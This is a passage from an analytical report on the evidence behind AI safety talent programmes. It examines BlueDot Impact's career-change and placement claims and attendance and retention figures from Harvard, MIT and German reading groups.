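| Entrants who had already planned to | 85 | 25% | £1,800 |
| Entrants who had expressed no interest | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

The 36% figure for the cohort includes 18 people who already had jobs in the field before the course, so it is a poor measure of the course's effect. The 31% is the growth in the number of people working in the field, from all causes. Only the 6% estimates careers that would not have happened without the course. If "most of the 20" meant as few as 11 people, that figure would fall to 3% and the cost per person would rise to about £13,700.

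The 31% and the 6% measure different things. BlueDot's own division of the 105 people shows that the course did not cause the whole rise from 5% to 37%, though a reader who sees only those two figures could easily assume it did.

### What the £440 leaves out

Even £13,700 is a modest price for a career, if the course was the cause. But the calculation leaves out several costs, and BlueDot did not break down the £440.

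The organisers offered facilitators £800 each. With about five participants in a group, that is roughly £160 per student if every facilitator took the money. Assessing the applications took two people two weeks, and running the course took one person another three months of full-time work. BlueDot does not say whether the £440 per student covers all of this, or the time Richard Ngo spent designing the curriculum. It is also unclear who counts as a student. If BlueDot meant only the roughly 243 people who took part, the total would be nearer £107,000, or £5,300 for each of the 20 changed plans.

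The largest omission is probably the value of participants' own time. The course asked for about five hours a week for eight weeks, or 40 hours in total, so BlueDot spent £11 for each hour a diligent participant put in. Anyone whose time was worth more than that contributed more than BlueDot did. Most participants were not working in the field two years later, and their hours count too, though many may have found the course worthwhile for other reasons.

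Someone who goes from an introductory course to a research job has often had more training in between, which a grant or another organisation may have paid for. The £7,500 is only the cost of the course per changed plan, so the full cost of producing someone who works in AI safety is higher.

### Whether the 20 would have come anyway

People who apply for a course have an incentive to sound keen on its subject. For this reason, the Cambridge organisers waited until after the summer 2021 round to ask participants how likely they had been to pursue a career in AI safety. The 20 applicants who wrote that they planned to do something else probably meant it, since they had an incentive to say the opposite.

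But people often end up in jobs they had not planned on. Researchers in the UK have surveyed doctors a year after they qualified and compared their preferred specialties with their jobs nine years later. *Aspirations to become an anaesthetist* found that 60% of the doctors whose first choice was anaesthesia in year one were anaesthetists in year ten, as were 3.1% of those who had not chosen it. Early choices were much less predictive in dermatology. *Career Choices and Career Progression of Junior Doctors in Dermatology* found that only 19% of those who chose the specialty in year one were practising it in year ten. Only 30% of the dermatologists working in year ten had considered it as a first, second or third choice in year one.

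The anaesthesia figures allow a rough test of BlueDot's estimate. BlueDot does not say how many of the 342 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, but it was at most 239, because 18 people were already in the field and 85 of the later entrants had said they wanted to join it. If 3.1% of those 239 had moved into AI safety without the course, that would be about seven people. That would leave 13 of the 20 unaccounted for, which fits BlueDot's view that the course accounts for most of them.

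The result depends heavily on that 3.1%, though. If the rate of unplanned entry were a little over 8%, it would account for all 20. A rate that high is plausible, because these people had already applied to spend two months reading about AI safety, so they were much closer to the field than a newly qualified surgeon is to anaesthesia. There were also far more openings by 2024, as BlueDot points out. But if only 100 people in the cohort had expressed no interest, unplanned entry would have to reach 20% to explain the result, and BlueDot's estimate would look much stronger. BlueDot could settle this part of the question by publishing how many people in the cohort expressed no interest on their application forms.

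As another rough check, the 83 people who filled in the summer 2021 round's feedback form put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at an average of 57.5% before the course and 68.0% after it. A 10.5-point rise among 342 people would mean 36 extra careers, which is more than 20 but far fewer than 105. Respondents recalled their earlier views after the course, and those who got a lot out of it may have been more likely to reply. People also tend to be optimistic when stating their chances. In the next round, only 36% of those offered a place were working in the field two years later. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 36 careers, and 20 is a reasonable guess.

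None of these calculations counts people the course put off. One participant in 2021 decided against a career in AI safety after taking it. If a few people in the 2022 cohort did the same and would otherwise have entered the field, the net number of additional careers would be lower than the number of changed plans, even if they made the right choice.

### How much sooner the 85 arrived

BlueDot makes a weaker claim about the 85 people who already wanted to work in AI safety, which is that the course helped them enter the field sooner or find better jobs. This may well be true, but it is harder to check. BlueDot doesn't report how many months sooner they entered, how much better their jobs were, or how many of the 85 answered the survey. People who liked a course are also likely to overstate how much it helped them when replying to its organisers.

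BlueDot does not say how many people in the cohort had already planned to work in AI safety. There were at most 304, so at least 28% of them entered the field within two years. Among the doctors, 19% of those whose early choice was dermatology ended up in it, compared with 60% for anaesthesia. A rate of 28% could therefore be better or worse than these people would have managed without the course.

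If the course brought each of the 85 into the field one month earlier, it added about seven years of work. At six months each, it added more than 42. If each of the 20 people who changed their plans stays in the field for five years, they will contribute 100 years of work. The course would have to bring the other 85 forward by about 14 months each to match that. BlueDot has no evidence of an effect that large, so the case for its impact depends mainly on the 20, even though they are less than a fifth of the new entrants.

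Other programmes have at least asked participants how many months they gained. In a reply to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, reported that 10% of its alumni thought it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. These figures are also participants' own guesses, and they concern papers rather than jobs. But BlueDot could have asked a similar question in its January 2024 survey to estimate the size of the claimed effect on the 85.

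Even an accurate acceleration figure would describe only the people who took the course. If an organisation would otherwise have hired someone equally good for the job, the field gained less than the alumnus did. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this or followed up the applicants they had rejected. BlueDot turned down 108 people in 2022 and had their application forms too, so it could have looked up their careers in the same way.

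### From the 2022 course to later ones

BlueDot Impact expects its later courses to have a greater effect than the 2022 one because it has improved the teaching and there are now more jobs for graduates. The 2022 curriculum was a fixed list of readings, with a few open-ended questions for each discussion. By 2024, participants also did exercises before each session and structured activities during it. In 2022, BlueDot struggled to find enough facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people it knew. It later began hiring teaching fellows, who have to pass a mock discussion before they start, work at least half time and lead several groups each. Automation also cut the work of running a course to about a fifth of one person's time.

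These changes probably improved the course, but the 2022 results do not show whether a better course changes more careers. BlueDot had no attendance records, so it could not check whether people who came every week entered the field more often than people who came twice. The effect might have come from the discussions, the reading list, meeting others with the same interest, or the encouragement of being accepted.

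The participants have changed as well. The founders had advertised the previous round mainly through mailing lists for AI safety and effective altruism, and most people who took the early courses had already read a book or some blog posts on the subject. By June 2024 BlueDot was paying to reach software professionals on LinkedIn and accepting about a third of applicants. Someone who first hears of AI safety from an advertisement is probably less likely to end up working on it than the typical 2022 applicant, but if they do, the course is more likely to be the reason. A later cohort could therefore have less than 36% of its participants working in the field and still contain more people whose plans the course had changed.

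## BlueDot in 2025 and 2026: the claim that 25% find impactful roles

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact stated on its home page that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. Its earlier careers figure was 37%, for the 2022 cohort. BlueDot explained how it arrived at the 37%, but it gave the newer figure in a single sentence with no explanation. The courses have also changed a great deal since 2022.

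### From a short online course to a grant

In early 2022, newcomers applied for an eight-week course, and some were rejected. By 2026, BlueDot offered something for people at almost every stage. The most accessible option is *The Future of AI*, a self-paced course with no prerequisites. It took two hours in April 2026, and by November BlueDot was sending complete newcomers to a free 90-minute course. BlueDot Impact's *Tech Lead*, a job notice from September 2025, gives 2027 targets of about 100,000 people a year through *The Future of AI*, or roughly 300 a day, and more than 4,000 people placed in high-impact AI safety work. Even if all 4,000 came from a single year's intake, they would be 4% of it. If the 25% claim covered everyone who finished this course, the rate would fall steeply as the course grew.

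The next step is *AGI Strategy*, which starts every month and has an application form. The specialist courses come after it, and BlueDot Impact lists them as 25 hours for governance, 30 for technical AI safety and 30 for biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* describes the Project Sprint, which adds 25 hours of individual work and a weekly one-hour check-in with an expert and about eight peers. BlueDot says past graduates have found roles, co-founders and funding through their projects, but doesn't give a number.

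BlueDot also gives alumni one-to-one advice and grants. By mid-April 2026, BlueDot Impact had made 77 "rapid grants" totalling just over $50,000, mostly to course participants and facilitators who needed computing power for research. The average grant was about $650, but six of the larger ones totalled $26,000. One recipient got $8,000 to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company. BlueDot raised the maximum grant to $10,000 in April and to $20,000 by November. It also offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into AI safety.

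BlueDot Impact gives founders separate help. In an undated post from about two months after the launch of *AGI Strategy*, it reported that the course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. It invited a handful to "incubator weeks" at its office and had given out $130,000 for two projects, one on insurance against AI risks and one on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A later job notice, *Head of Operations*, mentions plans to host 10 to 20 founders at a time.

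### Selecting people who are about to act

When BlueDot gave its April 2026 rejection rates, over half for *AGI Strategy* and about 75% for governance, it also explained whom it wanted. It looks for people already applying for roles, going to events, writing, or building things. It suggests that applicants to both courses ask themselves whether they will act fully on what they learn within six months, the same period used in the 25% claim. For the governance course, it wants people with a good chance of working in the institutions that govern advanced AI. Finishing *AGI Strategy* does not guarantee a place, and graduates whose main plan is to take another course may have to wait.

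BlueDot has sensible reasons for this. It says most people it rejects from the governance course want something else, such as help with corporate compliance, and are not bad candidates. A passive participant takes up a place in a small discussion group, and anyone can read the *AGI Strategy* materials online without applying. But someone already applying for AI safety jobs is more likely to have one six months later, even if the course has no effect.

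A hypothetical course that has no effect on anyone's career gets 1,000 applicants. Of these, 300 are already looking for work in the field, and 40% of them will find a role within six months. Of the other 700, 5% will. If the organisers admit everyone, 155 participants find roles, a placement rate of 15.5%. If they admit 400 people, including 280 of those already looking, 118 find roles and the rate is 29.5%. The rate has almost doubled, but the number of applicants who find roles is still 155, because 37 of those rejected also find one.

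If s is the share of participants who were already looking, the rate in this example is

placement rate = 0.40 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

which reaches 25% when s is about 57%. A course that taught nothing could therefore report BlueDot's figure if a little over half of its participants were already looking for work in the field. BlueDot's courses probably do have some effect, and they may help most when someone is about to make a move, which would justify the admissions policy. The placement rate would look much the same in either case.

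It is hard to say how much selection has raised BlueDot's own rate. BlueDot accepted 76% of applicants in early 2022 and fewer than half for *AGI Strategy* in April 2026, but it had already accepted only a third of LinkedIn applicants in June 2024. A recruiter's notice from 2026, Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, mentions more than 100 applications a day and a plan to grow from 3,000 to over 10,000 participants a year. At 100 applications a day, BlueDot could fill 10,000 places a year and still turn down more than 70% of applicants. A tool built by BlueDot's previous tech lead has also cut the time needed to review 1,000 applications from ten working days to two.

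### Graduates, roles and replies

The 2026 audit of 17 talent programmes criticised the 25% claim for having no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. BlueDot does not appear to have published a reply or a method note since. The criticism is fair, though BlueDot may well have unpublished records. PCDN's *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, a July 2025 notice for a job at BlueDot, allots 30% of the role to placement, including tracking what graduates go on to do.

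"Graduates" most naturally means people who completed a course and got a certificate. BlueDot also uses the looser words "alumni" and "trained", which may include people who dropped out.

The 25% figure may also depend on how BlueDot counts people who take several courses. Suppose someone finishes *AGI Strategy* in January, *Technical AI Safety* in March and a project in June, then starts a job in October, which is nine months after the first course, seven after the second and four after the project. This person counts as a success if BlueDot measures from the latest course, but not if it measures from the first. If BlueDot counts each completed course separately, the same person is one success and two failures. This could affect many people, because courses start every month and there is a recommended order for taking them.

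"Impactful roles" could also mean several things. The claim appears under a heading about building a career in AI safety, but some of the roles may be in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches. BlueDot does not say whether a three-month fellowship counts, or an engineering job without safety duties at an AI company. It also encourages people to work on bringing others into the field, for example in a post it published in October 2026 by staff member Chris Strahle, *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*. A graduate who followed this advice and became a recruiter might count too.

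BlueDot's own grants raise a similar question. If it pays a graduate to leave a job and work independently on AI safety, it could reasonably call that an impactful role, but readers would probably want to know who was paying. By late November 2026, BlueDot Impact had awarded $12.6 million in grants. If all of that had gone to career transition grants, it would have paid for 63 to 630 people. The true number must be lower, because BlueDot also funds research costs, events and new organisations. Even so, such grants could be a noticeable part of any count of placements.

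BlueDot does not say whether its 25% figure excludes people who were already in an impactful role before the course, though the word "land" suggests a new job. Its courses attract many people already in such roles. It designed the governance course partly for policy professionals who want to add AI expertise, and it prefers applicants already engaged with the subject. Counting only new jobs would still include people who move from one AI safety organisation to another, which does not add anyone to the field. BlueDot counted people already in the field separately for its 2022 cohort and could do the same for recent courses.

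Finally, BlueDot does not say how it learned about these roles or how many graduates it could not trace. *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit* describes the same problem at Generation, a non-profit that trains people for work and checks whether they have jobs 90 to 180 days later. Generation used to exclude people it had lost touch with from its placement rates, which fell slightly when it changed the formula.

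Providence College, in the United States, provides an example of a short but adequate note. Its *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* reports that 98% of people who completed its graduate programmes are employed or studying, and that the college verified outcomes for 192 of 294 graduates (65%), 66 through a survey and 126 through LinkedIn and other sources. If BlueDot had traced the same share of its graduates and found that 25% of those it traced had impactful roles, the rate for all graduates would be 16% if none of the others had such a role and 51% if all of them did. The higher figure is much less plausible, since people with good jobs in the field are usually easier to find.

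### The size of the field as a check

BlueDot's estimates of the field's size are a rough test of what "impactful" means. In its undated post about founders, BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people were working full time on AI safety. In October 2026, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people were working full time on making AI go well.

BlueDot had more than 10,000 alumni by then. If 25% of them had found full-time work on AI safety, that would be at least 2,500 people, or roughly the whole field. This cannot be right, because many people entered the field by other routes. Some of those alumni had not yet had six months to find a role, but BlueDot already claimed over 6,000 alumni on 20 March 2026, according to a copy of its home page in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact*. If three-quarters of those 6,000 had completed their course, a 25% rate would give 1,125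 placements. That would still be between a third and just over half of the field, without counting anyone who was already in it or took longer than six months to find work.

BlueDot may have taught a large share of the people now working on AI safety, but it is more likely that it counts a wider set of jobs as impactful or that the 25% comes from a few favourable rounds. Estimates of the field's size are also rough, and a broader definition of AI safety work could easily double them.

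The March copy has the same 25% claim as the November page, although BlueDot gained about 4,000 alumni in between. The rate may have stayed near 25%, or BlueDot may have calculated it once and never updated it, in which case the figure does not describe people who have taken the courses since.

### Why 1,000 out of 5,000 is a different measure

BlueDot reported in its September 2025 job notice that it had trained over 5,000 people since 2022 and that around 1,000 graduates were working in high-impact jobs. This works out to at most about 20%. That figure and the 25% measure different things, so both could be correct.

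A total counted on one date includes both people who finished three years earlier and people who finished the previous week. Suppose 5,000 people have graduated, 1,500 of them in the past three months. Of the 3,500 earlier graduates, 25% found a role within six months and still have it, while only 10% of the recent graduates have found one so far. The total is 875 + 150 = 1,025, or about 20% of all graduates, even though the six-month rate is 25%.

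Other differences raise the total, which can include graduates who took two years to find a role and those who had one before they applied. A six-month rate should exclude the first group and probably the second. But someone who found a role after four months and left it a year later would count in the six-month rate and not in the total. The denominators may also differ. If only 4,000 of the 5,000 people trained had completed a course, the 1,000 with high-impact jobs would be 25% of graduates. BlueDot might have calculated its figure this way, but it would then not measure how many graduates found roles within six months.

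BlueDot's totals have also grown quickly, and it has not updated all its pages at the same time.

| Date | People | Money raised | Where BlueDot gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 5,000 trained | $35 million | Notice for a tech lead |
| Undated, after the launch of *AGI Strategy* | Thousands a year | $34 million since 2022 | Post about founders |
| Around the start of 2026 | Over 6,000 trained | $25 million in 2025 alone | Notice for a head of operations |
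| 20 March 2026 | 6,000+ alumni | – | Home page |
| April 2026 | Over 7,000 trained | – | Profile on a jobs site |
| 26 April 2026 | Community of 8,000+ | – | Post about *AGI Strategy* |
| 15 November 2026 | 10,000+ alumni | – | Home page |
| 27 November 2026 | 10,000+ trained | $71 million | "About us" page |
| 4 December 2026 | 10,000+ alumni, 12,000 trained | – | *AGI Strategy* page |

The audit used the $35 million total, which matches the 2025 notice. BlueDot's $71 million is a later figure, so the two do not conflict. A course summary on BlueDot's website still has the older totals of 5,000 people and $35 million.

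BlueDot's history lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, but it is unclear whether 3,500 is an annual count or a running total. If the figures are separate annual counts, they add up to 4,800 by the end of 2024, leaving only a few hundred people for the first eight months of 2025 unless "over 5,000" was cautious or outdated. If 3,500 is a running total, BlueDot trained at least 1,500 people in those eight months. The answer affects how to interpret the 1,000 placements, because recent graduates would have had much less time to find a job.

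Dividing the money raised by the number of placements would be misleading for a similar reason. The $35 million raised by September 2025 works out to $35,000 for each of the 1,000 people placed. But $25 million of it came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy only that July, so it could hardly have paid for careers that had already begun. The remaining $10 million works out to $10,000 per placement, and only if the courses caused every placement.

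### Jobs, problems and Context Week

In April 2026, BlueDot Impact described its goal as getting people to work on the most important problems, and added that training was not enough. Its autumn posts go further. On 12 September, Erwan published *What we're building at BlueDot*, subtitled "The most important problems still need owners". BlueDot summarises the strategy as making sure capable people are responsible for these problems in AI safety and biosecurity. On 11 November, Li-Lian Ang followed with *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*. BlueDot advises newcomers to start with a problem they want to solve rather than with whatever jobs are open.

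By this standard, the 25% claim is an incomplete measure of success. It may not include a graduate who follows BlueDot's advice and spends six months working without pay on a neglected problem, but it probably includes one who takes a sought-after job that several other people could have done equally well. Counting graduates who take responsibility for a problem would be harder than counting jobs, since BlueDot would need to list the problems in advance, decide what makes someone responsible for one, and check whether anybody was already working on it.

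BlueDot Impact tried something closer to this with its first incubator week, described in *A BlueDot incubator v1*. The organisers brought seven people together for five days and, on the first morning, set a goal of producing at least one pair of co-founders ready to build something. By Friday the participants had written six documents, each matching a problem with a possible solution. A week later the organisers were still unsure whether they had met their goal, but anyone could eventually check whether two of the seven had started an organisation together.

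Context Week, a four-day residential experiment in Berkeley, California, had a less definite aim. *Can you teach context?*, by Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman (BlueDot, 10 September 2026), describes it as an attempt to help people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute. According to BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, 24 people took part from 31 August to 3 September, some of whom already worked in the field. They read primary sources on AI's capabilities and risks, debated assigned positions, wrote about futures they would like to see, and compared strategies for responding to advanced AI. Each drafted a career memo with options, open questions and possible next steps, and got feedback from facilitators, practitioners and other participants.

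BlueDot's page about the week lists these activities but no results, though the memos could provide some. If participants had also written down their plans on the first morning, independent readers could have compared the two versions without knowing which came first, and judged whether the later plans were more specific or better argued. The organisers could then check in March 2027, six months after the week ended, how many participants had taken the steps they had planned.

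A placement rate would be much less informative for such a small group. If six of the 24 had found new roles by then, the rate would be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 47%. BlueDot would also have to separate out the participants who already worked in the field, which would leave an even smaller group.

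## Harvard, MIT and Germany: who keeps attending a local reading group

Most student groups teach too few people for a placement rate to mean much, but they can count how many people keep attending. Organisers at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published such counts for autumn 2022, and organisers of a German programme published them for winter 2023 and summer 2024. In these three rounds, between 37% and 54% of participants stopped coming or didn't complete the course. The organisers suggested several reasons, including starting too late in the semester, but published no record of why individuals left.

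### From 15 readers to 130

Harvard's group, now called AISST, began in spring 2022 as a weekly meeting for people already interested in AI safety. According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022), the organisers invited likely members one by one, and nearly everyone joined. Members had to be considering a career in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They had dinner, read in silence for about half of each two-hour meeting, and then discussed the text. An organiser messaged most members before most meetings, asking them to say if they would be away. After three months the group had more than 15 active members.

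For the autumn, the organisers planned an introductory course, training in machine learning engineering, and small research projects. The course soon took up most of their time. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, published that December, reported that over 230 people had applied and about 130 had enrolled in 13 weekly groups across the two universities. About 60 were still attending. Two smaller groups on AI governance had kept 14 of their 15 participants.

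These figures imply that about 57% of applicants to the main course enrolled. About 46% of those who enrolled, or 26% of applicants, were still attending near the end. The organisers didn't say how many sessions a person had to attend to be counted among the 60, so that figure shouldn't be read as the number of graduates. Some of the 130 who enrolled may never have turned up, in which case more than 46% of those who started were still attending near the end.

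The governance groups' 93% looks far better, but one more departure would have cut it to 87%. A reader of the update suspected that these participants were mostly interested in AI governance already, and wondered whether the main course's groups of ten were too large and had contributed to its losses. The governance groups had seven or eight people each, so their result fits both explanations.

More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the expansion, which included the programmes, a new office at Harvard and two retreats. Over ten weeks, that comes to at least 1,300 hours, or about 18 for each of the 74 people still attending either course. The organisers didn't say how much of this time they spent on the courses alone.

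### Whether MIT started too late

The organisers said MIT's programmes lost significantly more people than Harvard's, but didn't give separate numbers. The gap could have been wide. If each university had enrolled 65 people, for example, Harvard could have kept 40 (62%) and MIT 20 (31%).

In the summary of their update, the organisers suggested that MIT had started too late in the semester. This is plausible, because a few weeks into term students have already committed their evenings to other courses and clubs, and a late course ends closer to exams. The organisers had made this harder by stretching a seven-week curriculum to ten weeks so that people could read during meetings, which removed the homework but added three weeks in which someone could drop out.

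The update lists timing alongside three other possible causes: MIT's lack of an office, fewer friends joining together, and a particular dislike of reading groups at MIT. Harvard's participants nearly always met in the same office, while MIT's met in classrooms all over campus. MIT's group also held no advanced meetings for experienced members until late in the term, which the organisers thought had weakened its sense of community. Because these differences occurred together, comparing the two universities cannot show how much the late start mattered.

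The organisers could have separated the effect of the term's timing from other causes of falling attendance by starting some of MIT's groups three weeks before the others and logging attendance. If both sets of groups had shrunk in the same week of term, deadlines would be the likely cause. If both had shrunk in the same week of the course, the syllabus or an ordinary loss of interest would be more likely.

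The syllabus may well have affected attendance. Many participants named recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, as their favourite topic. It came in weeks 7 and 8, after many people had left, and the organisers planned to introduce technical material earlier. But only people who had stayed that long could have chosen it, so it might have done less to keep those who left. The organisers sometimes gave different readings to different groups, which is a good way to test this, but they published no attendance figures for those trials.

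MIT's group has since shortened its course. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, the autumn 2026 round began in the week of 28 September and lasts eight weeks. Without a break, it would end in the week of 16 November, the week before Thanksgiving. A ten-week course with the same start would have run into December.

### Finishing with nowhere to go

The organisers' other main regret was spending too much effort on newcomers and too little on experienced members. One organiser commented that the only real activities for full members were the weekly members' meeting and the end-of-semester retreats. Few members could lead an introductory group, because nearly all the facilitators were doctoral students or full-time researchers. A research programme paired 20 students with mentors, but it didn't start until late October, so most of the students did little research.

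A shortage of places limits a conversion rate however keen people are. If F people finish a course and the next stage has K places,

conversion rate ≤ K / F

The research programme had 20 places and the main course still had 60 people, so at most a third could have gone on to the programme, and fewer if some places went to outsiders. With 120 finishers and the same 20 places, the limit would have been 17%. The funnel would then have counted at least 100 people as lost, including some who wanted to continue. Organisers would have to record who asked for a next step, as well as who got one, to distinguish those people from the ones who had lost interest.

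More places might not have been enough, though. The same organiser said most full members were too busy for the research programme. They may have needed something that took less time, such as an advanced reading group, rather than more mentors.

Membership figures give a rough idea of how many newcomers stayed. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported that the Harvard group had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and roughly 50 other students in its course. The original group had about 15 members, so it had grown by about 20. If all 20 came from the 60 people who had kept attending in the autumn, a third of those 60 became members, or 15% of everyone who enrolled. The share could be higher if some of the original members had left, or lower if others joined without taking the course. The two retreats drew 85 people, but these included facilitators, mentors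 and professional researchers, so the total is a poor measure of how many newcomers took a further step.

Organisers from 13 university AI safety groups later pooled their advice on such problems. Seven universities contributed written reviews, and about 15 organisers voted on a list of claims at a workshop. They agreed by nine votes to two that participants should read during sessions, since many don't read properly at home. By the same margin, they favoured accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses. They also recommended providing dinner and printed readings, and using an application form that takes at least 15 minutes, which puts off people likely to drop out. They were less sure about course length: around seven weeks seemed right to most, but five of the seven who took a side thought newcomers should start with something shorter, so that organisers would waste less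 effort on people who soon leave.

The votes are informed opinions, and the organisers published no retention rates with them. All the voters also thought groups should remove inactive members, which, like strict admission, can raise retention rates without helping anyone to stay. None of the claims they voted on covered recording attendance or following up with people who had left.

Organisers at the University of Buenos Aires found that most participants did the reading before class but almost none did the exercises. They began splitting each session in two, with a summary for people who hadn't prepared and open questions for those who had.

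### Two German cohorts

AIS Collab Germany kept more detailed records. It ran discussion groups, mostly online, for students and professionals new to AI safety. Organisers logged attendance every week and sent an anonymous survey at the end. The table compares its two cohorts with the main Harvard and MIT course.

| | Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | Germany, winter 2023 | Germany, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
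| Applied | Over 230 | 118 | 83 |
| Accepted or enrolled | About 130 | At least 112 | 82 |
| Attended at least once | – | 63 | 60 |
| Still attending (US) or completed (Germany) | About 60 | 30 | 38 |
| Last count as a share of applicants | 26% | 25% | 46% |
| As a share of people accepted or enrolled | 46% | 25–27% | 46% |
| As a share of people who attended | – | 48% | 63% |

The Harvard and MIT course kept the same percentage of its accepted applicants as the German summer cohort, even though the German organisers accepted almost everyone. But the equal percentages are partly a coincidence, because the American organisers counted people who were still attending, while the German organisers counted people who had met a condition for finishing.

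The last row probably explains the 63% completion rate that AI Safety Collab, a programme run by the European AI safety network ENAIS, advertised for its international course. *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., gergo and ENAIS, 2025) attributes the rate to "recent cohorts". The German summer cohort had a 63% completion rate among people who came at least once. For the two German cohorts together, the rate was 55% (68 of 123), or 34% of everyone who applied.

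The share of applicants who completed the course nearly doubled between winter and summer. About half of this improvement came from a rise in the share who attended at least once, from 53% to 72%. AIS Collab Germany recommended asking people when they were free before forming groups, which suggests that inconvenient meeting times had kept some applicants from attending.

Weekly attendance started at about 90% in winter and fell to 40% by week 8. In summer it started at 78%, fell to 38% in weeks 6 and 7, and ended at about 48%. These must be shares of the roughly 60 people who attended at all, since 90% of the 118 winter applicants would be 106, more than the number who attended. Attendance therefore fell from about 57 people to 25 in winter, and from 47 to 23 in summer before recovering to 29.

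In both rounds, more people completed the course than came to the last session (30 against 25, and 38 against 29). AIS Collab Germany didn't define a successful completion, but it must have allowed for absences. Attendance recovered in the summer round, so at least six people came back after missing a session. An organiser who counted attendance only in week 6 or 7 would have taken them for dropouts. The Harvard and MIT organisers published only one such count, so they may have missed some people who were away that week.

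The summer recovery is weak evidence that end-of-semester exams were not the main cause of the drop in attendance. If they were, attendance should have been lowest in the final week, as it was in winter but not in summer. However, AIS Collab Germany gave no calendar dates for the sessions, and exams would not have affected the professionals who took part.

The German records also cast doubt on the complaint that Harvard and MIT's groups were too large. In winter the German organisers ran 12 to 14 groups, so each began with about five active participants and had around two by week 8, unless they merged some. Harvard and MIT's groups began with ten and shrank to four or five. Ten people may be too many for everyone to speak in the first week, but a group that size can lose half its members and still hold a discussion. In summer the German programme had nine groups for 60 people, and more of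 them finished.

### A quarter of eight people

AIS Collab Germany reported that around 25% of participants in each cohort planned careers related to AI safety, but these percentages cover only the people who answered the survey, about 18 of 63 in winter and 8 of 60 in summer. That amounts to four or five people in winter and two in summer. Even if the eight summer respondents were a random sample of their cohort, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 65%, and they were probably more enthusiastic than the rest.

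The survey also asked whether participants would have engaged with AI safety without the course. About half of the winter respondents (nine people) and a quarter of the summer respondents (two people) said no. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, so the summer cohort may not have had a larger share of people who would have found the subject anyway.

Participants answered at the end of the course, so they could report their plans but not what they later did. AIS Collab Germany counted optional projects and received fewer than five in winter and two in summer. BlueDot received projects from half of its June 2024 participants, but its project was part of the course. The German organisers considered making theirs compulsory and offering a small prize as an incentive. If completion had required a project and submissions had not increased, the summer completion rate would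 have been at most 3% instead of 63%.

The German organisers estimated that they spent nine to ten hours of work for each person who completed the course, or 270 to 300 hours in total for winter. If each of the 16 moderators had spent two hours a week on the course for eight weeks, they would have used 256 of those hours, leaving very little for recruitment and administration. Either moderators spent less time, or the estimate leaves out some of their work. The total is still much lower than at Harvard and MIT, where the hours also covered an office and two retreats.

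### Who hears from the people who leave

Volunteers have little time to keep records. In *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)* (2025), gergo, a field-building blogger, argues that local organisers do a lot of administration that a central team could take over. AI Safety Collab does this by handling applications and scheduling for many groups. With shared records, organisers could also see whether someone who left one group had joined another.

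Organisers mostly follow up the people who stay. At Harvard and MIT they paid particular attention to the most engaged participants and introduced them to professional researchers. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Local Organizer Sign-ups Open* asks organisers to meet engaged participants individually after the course. This is a sensible use of volunteers' time if the aim is to help people into the field, but organisers learn more about why people stayed than why others left.

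Organisers could fill much of this gap by sending a short message to anyone who misses two sessions. They could ask whether the person left because of the meeting time, other coursework, the readings or the group, or because they had decided the subject was not for them. Even 20 replies from MIT in 2022 would have been better evidence about the late start than anything the organisers published. AIS Collab Germany could use its attendance logs to work out whom to ask. Its survey answers are anonymous, so nobody can match them to the logs or to participants' later careers. The organisers recommended another survey three months after the course, which would be more useful if participants gave their names.

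### The groups since then

Both American groups now offer much more to people who finish the introductory course. MIT's group has an office, where about ten participants and two facilitators meet each week over dinner. Graduates of the course can apply for membership, which gives them research discussions, technical training and access to the office at all hours. Harvard's group, AISST, also expects membership applicants to have taken one of its introductory courses. A separate local organisation runs a research fellowship that shares workspace with the two groups. *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* advertises $8,000 for ten weeks, plus housing.

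AISST had about 95 members in 2025, up from 35 in March 2023. MIT AI Alignment claims over 300 active members and more than 1,300 people on Slack, but it doesn't define "active", so the two groups' membership figures are hard to compare. It also lists 43 papers by members and alumni and names several of their employers, but doesn't give a total for people working in the field. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (Khire, yix and colleagues) does include such a total. The Harvard and MIT groups' current course pages don't list how many people finish.

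The German programme became part of a much larger one. AIS Collab Germany's figures for spring 2025 show 372 applicants, 312 acceptances and 236 people in discussion groups. Of those 236, 32 came from London and 12 from Berlin. The organisers reported that 76% of accepted people had become active, up from 73% the summer before, but the two figures use different definitions. In 2024 they counted people as active once they had attended a session, and in 2025 they counted everyone who had a group. If a tenth of the 236 never attended, the comparable figure for 2025 would be 68%, lower than the year before. The organisers left the spaces for attendance and completion blank.

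In December 2025, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) reported a completion rate of 54% for recent cohorts. If this was calculated in the same way as the earlier 63%, the programme was keeping a smaller share of its participants as it grew. The organisers also announced a shorter course, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, and said they could not afford to pay facilitators.

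A shorter course will probably have a higher completion rate even if it is no better at keeping people from one week to the next. In the German winter cohort, attendance fell from 90% to 40% over seven weeks, an average loss of about 11% of those attending each week. At that rate,

attendance in week 5 = 90% × 0.89⁴ ≈ 57%

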